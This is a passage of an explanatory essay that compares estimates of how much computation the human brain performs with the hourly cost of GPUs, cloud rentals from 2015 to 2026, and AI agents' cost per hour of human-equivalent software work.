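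The communication method compares how much information brains and computers move. Carlsmith's shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), mentions two estimates made this way, which differ by a factor of 100 or more. He had not checked either. AI Impacts estimated 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A loose comparison by the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggests that a single NVIDIA V100 chip moves at least as much information as a brain, which would put the brain at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less.

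Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. These are his personal judgements, and he stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus. He found the arguments for a figure below his mechanistic range somewhat stronger than those for a figure above it.

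### What Carlsmith's figures cost

Carlsmith gives no hourly cost, but he does quote a price for the V100, which cost about $10,000 and could perform up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Spreading that price over three years of continuous use gives:

$$\frac{\$10{,}000}{26{,}280 \text{ hours}} \approx \$0.38 \text{ an hour for } 10^{14} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

| FLOP/s | V100s needed | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (bottom of the mechanistic range) | One-tenth of a chip | $0.04 |
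| 10¹⁵ (more likely than not enough) | 10 | $3.80 |
| 10¹⁷ (top of the mechanistic range) | 1,000 | $380 |
| 10²¹ (under 10% chance of needing more) | 10 million | $3.8 million |

By Carlsmith's odds, $3.80 an hour would more likely than not buy enough arithmetic to match a brain, and there was at least a 90% chance that $3.8 million an hour would. The lower price is well under the wage that AI Impacts had used. AI Impacts had put the chance that hardware had already reached the threshold at 30%, giving most of the weight to brain estimates of at least 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. At its 2017 hardware prices, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would cost $1.14 to $114 an hour, and nearly all of that range is below $100.

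But the $3.80 figure assumes that the chips run at their theoretical peak in half precision, and it leaves out the rest of the computer. Carlsmith also cites Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, including development, and performed 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Spread over three years, that comes to $95 an hour for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 25 times as much as on V100s. Fugaku's speed was measured on a double-precision benchmark and its price covers a complete system, so the gap has much the same causes as the one between AI Impacts' two surveys.

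Memory could add even more to the cost. Carlsmith assumes the computer has enough memory, and can move data quickly enough, to keep all its arithmetic units busy. A program that stored one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would need 100 terabytes. The larger version of the V100 holds 32 gigabytes, so keeping everything in the chips' own memory would take over 3,000 chips, at about $1,200 an hour, even though ten could do the arithmetic. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain-sized network, storing its connections would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so his program recalculated them at every step. Software that did the brain's job in some other way might need much less memory, but nobody had written it.

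The hourly cost leaves out the work of creating that software. In machine learning this means training, or running a system over and over while adjusting it. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. A computer that can run a brain-like system for $3.80 an hour could therefore be on sale long before anyone could afford to train the system.

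## Estimates from AI chips and cloud rentals, 2021 to 2026

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) contains a far higher hourly price than Carlsmith's figures suggest. It was an entry in Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest on the future of AI. Open Philanthropy had also commissioned Carlsmith's report. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI who had trained in semiconductor physics. They asked what it would take for AI to do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour by 2043.

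They based their price on NVIDIA's H100, then the newest AI chip. In the best case, with low-precision numbers and every circuit busy, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. They counted on 10¹⁵ of useful work, which they called optimistic. The cheapest cloud rental in May 2023 was $4.76 an hour, and they assumed that a very large customer might pay $2.50. The chip and its electricity alone cost about $1 an hour over five years, so the rent could not fall much further. They put the brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s:

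$$\frac{10^{20}}{10^{15}} \times \$2.50 = \$250{,}000 \qquad \frac{10^{21}}{10^{15}} \times \$2.50 = \$2.5 \text{ million} \qquad \text{per hour}$$

At the actual rent of $4.76, the range would have been $476,000 to $4.76 million. But if Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, one H100 matches the brain's computing for $2.50 an hour.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated how much computing a brain does, and gave an 80% chance that AI would need between a ten-thousandth of that amount and ten thousand times that amount. They also expected chips to deliver 10 to 100 times more FLOP/s per dollar within about 15 years. Even with a 100-fold improvement, $25 an hour would buy only 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so AI would have to run on between a hundredth and a thousandth of the computing they think a brain does. Combining the two uncertainties, they gave a 16% chance that the cost would fall below $25 an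 hour by 2043, assuming someone has already invented the algorithms and a way to train them faster than people learn. This was the lowest of the ten probabilities they multiplied to reach their overall estimate of 0.4%.

### How complicated a neuron is

The starting point for their brain estimate was a count of 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving about one spike a second. At one FLOP per spike, that makes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Ajeya Cotra, who forecast AI timelines for Open Philanthropy in 2020, had used this figure with a tenfold safety margin. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied it by 1,000 because neurons are complicated, and by another 100 because neurons compute even when they stay silent:

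$$10^{15} \times 10^3 \times 10^2 = 10^{20} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

The factor of 1,000 comes from an experiment by Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained an artificial neural network to predict when a pyramidal neuron, the main type in the cortex, would fire. The network needed about 1,000 artificial units and hundreds of thousands of parameters (adjustable numbers). Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concluded that a real neuron is equivalent to about 1,000 artificial ones. They also pointed out that a synapse contains hundreds of proteins, which seemed unnecessary to them if it only stored a single number.

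Counting units overstates the difference. With 10¹⁵ synapses shared among 10¹¹ neurons, each neuron has about 10,000 inputs, and an artificial unit with that many inputs has 10,000 parameters. A network with 500,000 parameters is therefore about 50 times as large as one such unit, not 1,000 times. Running the network directly would take about 2 FLOP per parameter at each step. For 10¹¹ neurons, that comes to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at 100 steps a second and 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 1,000 steps a second. So the experiment can support a figure near theirs only if the model has to update every neuron about 1,000 times a second.

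Copying neurons this closely also has to be necessary. The H100 uses about 80,000 transistors for each half-precision operation it can perform in a clock cycle. Accurately simulating the physics of one of those transistors would take many operations, so estimating the chip's speed that way would give a number far too high. Less of a neuron's complexity may be wasted, but the experiment can't settle this, because it measures how hard a neuron is to imitate and not how much of the imitated detail contributes to thought. The proteins are weak evidence too, because a synapse also has to build and repair itself.

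Carlsmith based one of his highest estimates on an earlier version of the experiment, but he still thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough.

The factor of 100 is harder to defend as a criticism of Carlsmith's estimate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that he and Cotra had counted computation only when neurons fire, about once a second, although a neuron can fire 100 times a second and must continually compute whether to fire. They compared this to estimating the size of a computer file by counting only the 1s. The criticism fits Cotra's simple multiplication, but Carlsmith had counted firing decisions separately, whether or not any spikes arrive. Checking 10¹¹ neurons 100 times a second takes only 10¹³ FLOP/s if each check takes one FLOP. The full factor of 100 would apply only if a model recalculated every synapse at every step, including synapses that had received no spikes.

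Without that factor, their brain estimate falls to between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and the price to between $2,500 and $25,000 an hour, which is still far above a typical hourly wage. Most of their remaining disagreement with Carlsmith is over how much of a neuron's internal complexity a computer has to reproduce.

### Whether a gaming card is enough

The figure could also be much lower. If the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, each synapse receives at most one spike a second, and each spike takes one FLOP to model, then matching the brain takes at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Even this could be too high, since a program might do the work of a group of neurons without modelling any of them. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card released in 2022 at $1,599, performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in single precision. Spread over three years of continuous use, its price comes to 6 cents an hour.

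One objection is that a GPU reaches such speeds only on dense matrix arithmetic, which multiplies large grids of numbers with few zeros. In the brain, each neuron connects to a small share of the others, and few neurons are active at any moment. To run the same network as dense matrices, a program has to fill in the missing connections with zeros. If this multiplies the number of connections by ten and the program updates each one 100 times a second, it needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Silent synapses would then take as much computing as active ones, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed, but because of the hardware rather than the biology.

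Memory can raise the cost further. A program that runs one brain in real time uses each connection strength once and then has to fetch the next. At one byte per FLOP, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would require moving 10¹⁴ bytes a second, and an RTX 4090 can move about 10¹². Moving the data alone would take about 100 cards, which together cost about $6 an hour. Storing 10¹⁴ connections at one byte each would take more than 4,000 cards with 24 gigabytes apiece, at a total of about $250 an hour.

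The answer to both objections is that these costs apply to a copy of the brain's wiring, which a programmer doesn't need to make. A brain represents an idea with a scattered set of active neurons, but a program could use a serial number. It could also replace a cluster of 100 neurons with one function that does the same job.

Language models offer a rough test of whether the brain's sparse wiring gives it an advantage. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, takes about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP to run twice. If the language areas are a tenth of a brain that performs 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, they use between 3 × 10¹¹ and 3 × 10¹² FLOP in 0.3 seconds. If two runs of GPT-3 accomplish about as much thinking as the language areas do in that time, the brain gets no obvious advantage from its wiring. But the comparison depends on a guess about what counts as similar, and GPT-3 learned from far more text than any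 person reads. The brain's many extra connections might allow it to learn from less text.

This is a good reply to the claim that AI needs all the computation it would take to imitate sparse wiring on a GPU, but it doesn't establish that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is an upper bound. Establishing that would require knowing how the more compact program works.

### Chip prices and rents since 2020

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends. The study found that GPUs delivered about 26% more FLOP/s per dollar each year from 2006 to 2021. At that rate, prices fall tenfold in ten years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought 20% was more realistic because the fast progress before 2008 had not lasted. At 20%, a tenfold fall takes almost 13 years. Both times are within the range of 10 to 16 years that AI Impacts found in 2017.

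NVIDIA's eight-chip systems followed a similar trend. In 2023 dollars, the V100 system cost $183,000 at its launch in 2017 and the H100 system cost $349,000 in 2023. With the purchase price spread over three years, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in half precision cost $7 an hour on the V100 system and $0.83 on the H100 system. However, the H100's rated speed assumes that the chip can skip some of the zeros in a calculation, which doubles its speed. Without this assumption, the cost is about $1.70, roughly a quarter of the 2017 cost, so computing per dollar improved by 27% a year.

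Most of the improvement came from faster clocks and from designs that did more arithmetic with each transistor. Cheaper transistors contributed little, since the number of transistors per dollar fell slightly from the A100 to its successor, the H100. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that clock speeds could rise much further.

Rental prices fell quickly at first. An H100 cost $6.62 an hour in late 2023, $3.91 a year later and about $2.80 at the end of 2025, according to the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The index combines prices from many cloud companies with a survey of rental contracts. Rates on one-year contracts were lower, and by October 2025 they had fallen to $1.70 an hour, below the $2.50 that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had assumed for a very large customer.

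Rental prices then rose. In SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), one-year contracts reached $2.35 by March 2026, up almost 40% for a chip more than three years old. AI agents were using far more computing than before, and a shortage of memory chips had raised the price of new servers, so some cloud companies delayed buying them. Most of the industry had expected older chips to lose value as NVIDIA's faster Blackwell generation arrived. The composite index hardly moved over the same months, probably because it includes advertised prices, which SemiAnalysis says often change only after contract prices do.

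In mid-October, the median advertised rate for an H100 was still above the actual rental price, at $3.53 an hour against $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). By 28 November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the hourly price at $2.95 for the H100, $6.88 for the H200, $9.52 for the Blackwell B200 and $10.85 for the Blackwell B300.

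At these prices, arithmetic cost more to rent on newer chips than on the H100. A B200 has a half-precision peak of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so 10¹⁵ FLOP/s cost $4.23 an hour. The H200 is no faster at arithmetic than the H100, but it has more memory and moves data faster, and customers were paying more than twice as much for it. This gives some support to the view that memory will be the larger expense for a brain-sized program. Prices for Blackwell chips such as the B200 are less certain, since SemiAnalysis put the B200 at only $3.68 an hour in the spring. Rents may have more than doubled since then, or the two sources may be measuring different things.

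Overall, rents rose in 2026 while the price of AI output plunged, according to Phillips (2026) in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*. The rise may be ending. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply, although EconoTimes' figures show that the H100, H200 and B200 all became more expensive that week.

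### The cost of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s from 2015 to 2026

Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is a convenient amount for comparing the prices in different years:

| Year | Cost per hour | What the price covers | Precision | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | About $100 | Buying graphics cards and CPUs | 64 bits | Measured on a benchmark |
| 2017 | $1.14 to $114 | Buying graphics cards (low) or supercomputers (high) | 32 bits (low), 64 bits (high) | Peak (low), measured (high) |
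| 2020 | $3.80 | Buying V100 chips, without the rest of the computer | 16 bits | Peak |
| 2023 | $2.50 assumed, $4.76 on the market | Renting an H100 | 16 bits | Assumed useful speed, close to the peak |
| November 2026 | $2.95 | Renting an H100 | 16 bits | Same assumption as 2023 |

Much of the fall from $100 to $2.95 is due to the use of shorter numbers. An H100 peaks at about 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, which AI Impacts used in 2015, so renting 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at that precision would cost $44 an hour. Whether the switch to shorter numbers counts as real progress depends on how much precision is needed to match the brain. Carlsmith guessed that 8 bits would be enough for the effect of a spike, and if he was right, the extra digits in the 2015 estimate were unnecessary.

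The table also understates progress for people who rent. At Amazon's 2015 price for CPU machines, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s cost $12,000 an hour, about 4,000 times as much as in 2026. The purchase prices in the first three rows leave out electricity, buildings and profit, which the 2023 and 2026 rents include. This is why the cost seems to have stayed the same since 2020 even though the chips kept improving.

The H100 rows depend on keeping the chip busy. If a program reaches only half the assumed speed, the 2026 price becomes $5.90.

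In 2015, Grace forecast that the cost of the spiking network's 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would fall from $100,000 an hour to $100 by 2027. At the November 2026 rent, it costs $2,950. The price has fallen by a factor of about 34 and would have to fall by another factor of nearly 30 within about a year to meet the forecast. Even if the H100 achieves its best-case 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the cost is about $740, or seven times the forecast. The forecast will almost certainly be wrong, mainly because it assumed that prices would fall tenfold every four years. If computing per dollar improves at Epoch AI's rate of 26% a year, the cost will fall from $2,950 to $100 in about 2041.

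### What AI agents cost per hour of work

The philosopher Toby Ord took a different approach, which needs no estimate of the brain. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, compared AI agents with people by the price of finished work. He used a chart from METR, an organisation that tests how long a software task an AI agent can complete. METR measures each task by the time a skilled person needs for it, and an agent's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Ord divided the cost of running the agent by the length of its horizon:

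$$\text{hourly cost} = \frac{\text{cost of running the agent on a task}}{\text{hours a person would need for the same task}}$$

An agent's horizon grows as it spends more on computing, but eventually extra spending adds almost nothing. Ord found the point on each agent's curve where it did an hour's worth of human work for the least money. The cost at this "sweet spot" ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer.

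Longer tasks cost much more per hour. Grok 4's hourly cost rose from $0.40 to $13 as its performance began to level off. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, while o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Ord saw moderate evidence that the hourly cost was rising as agents took on longer work, but warned that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and might be several times too high. Half of the attempts at the horizon fail, so if a customer can recognise a failure and try again, the expected cost of a success is twice the cost of an attempt.

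Ord published these figures in December 2025, and newer models have since overtaken the ones he covered. Costs may now be higher or lower. Phillips attributes the sharp fall in the price of AI output during 2026 to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, which should make a given task cheaper. But agents also now attempt longer tasks, which cost more per hour in Ord's data.

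These prices can be turned into computing power by asking how much hardware the same money would rent. An H100 cost about $2.80 an hour when Ord was writing:

| Agent and task | Cost per human hour | FLOP/s the money would rent for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 at its cheapest | $0.40 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| o3 at its cheapest | $40 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| GPT-5 on two-hour tasks | $120 | 4.3 × 10¹⁶ |
| o3 at its full horizon | $350 | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ |

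Nearly all of these figures fall within Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and all are far below 10²⁰. They show that software can do some skilled work with far less computing than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attribute to a brain. They are poor estimates of the brain's capacity, because a task can require much less computing than the brain is capable of. A pocket calculator, for example, can do an hour of a clerk's long division with a tiny amount of arithmetic. METR's tasks are also limited to software, while an engineer's brain can do unrelated tasks such as cooking.

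The conversion from dollars to FLOP/s is also rough. The price of an AI model's output may include the seller's profit, and a company competing for customers may charge less than its computing costs. In 2026 the price of output fell while the rent for chips rose, so a cheaper hour of AI work did not necessarily mean the work took less computing.
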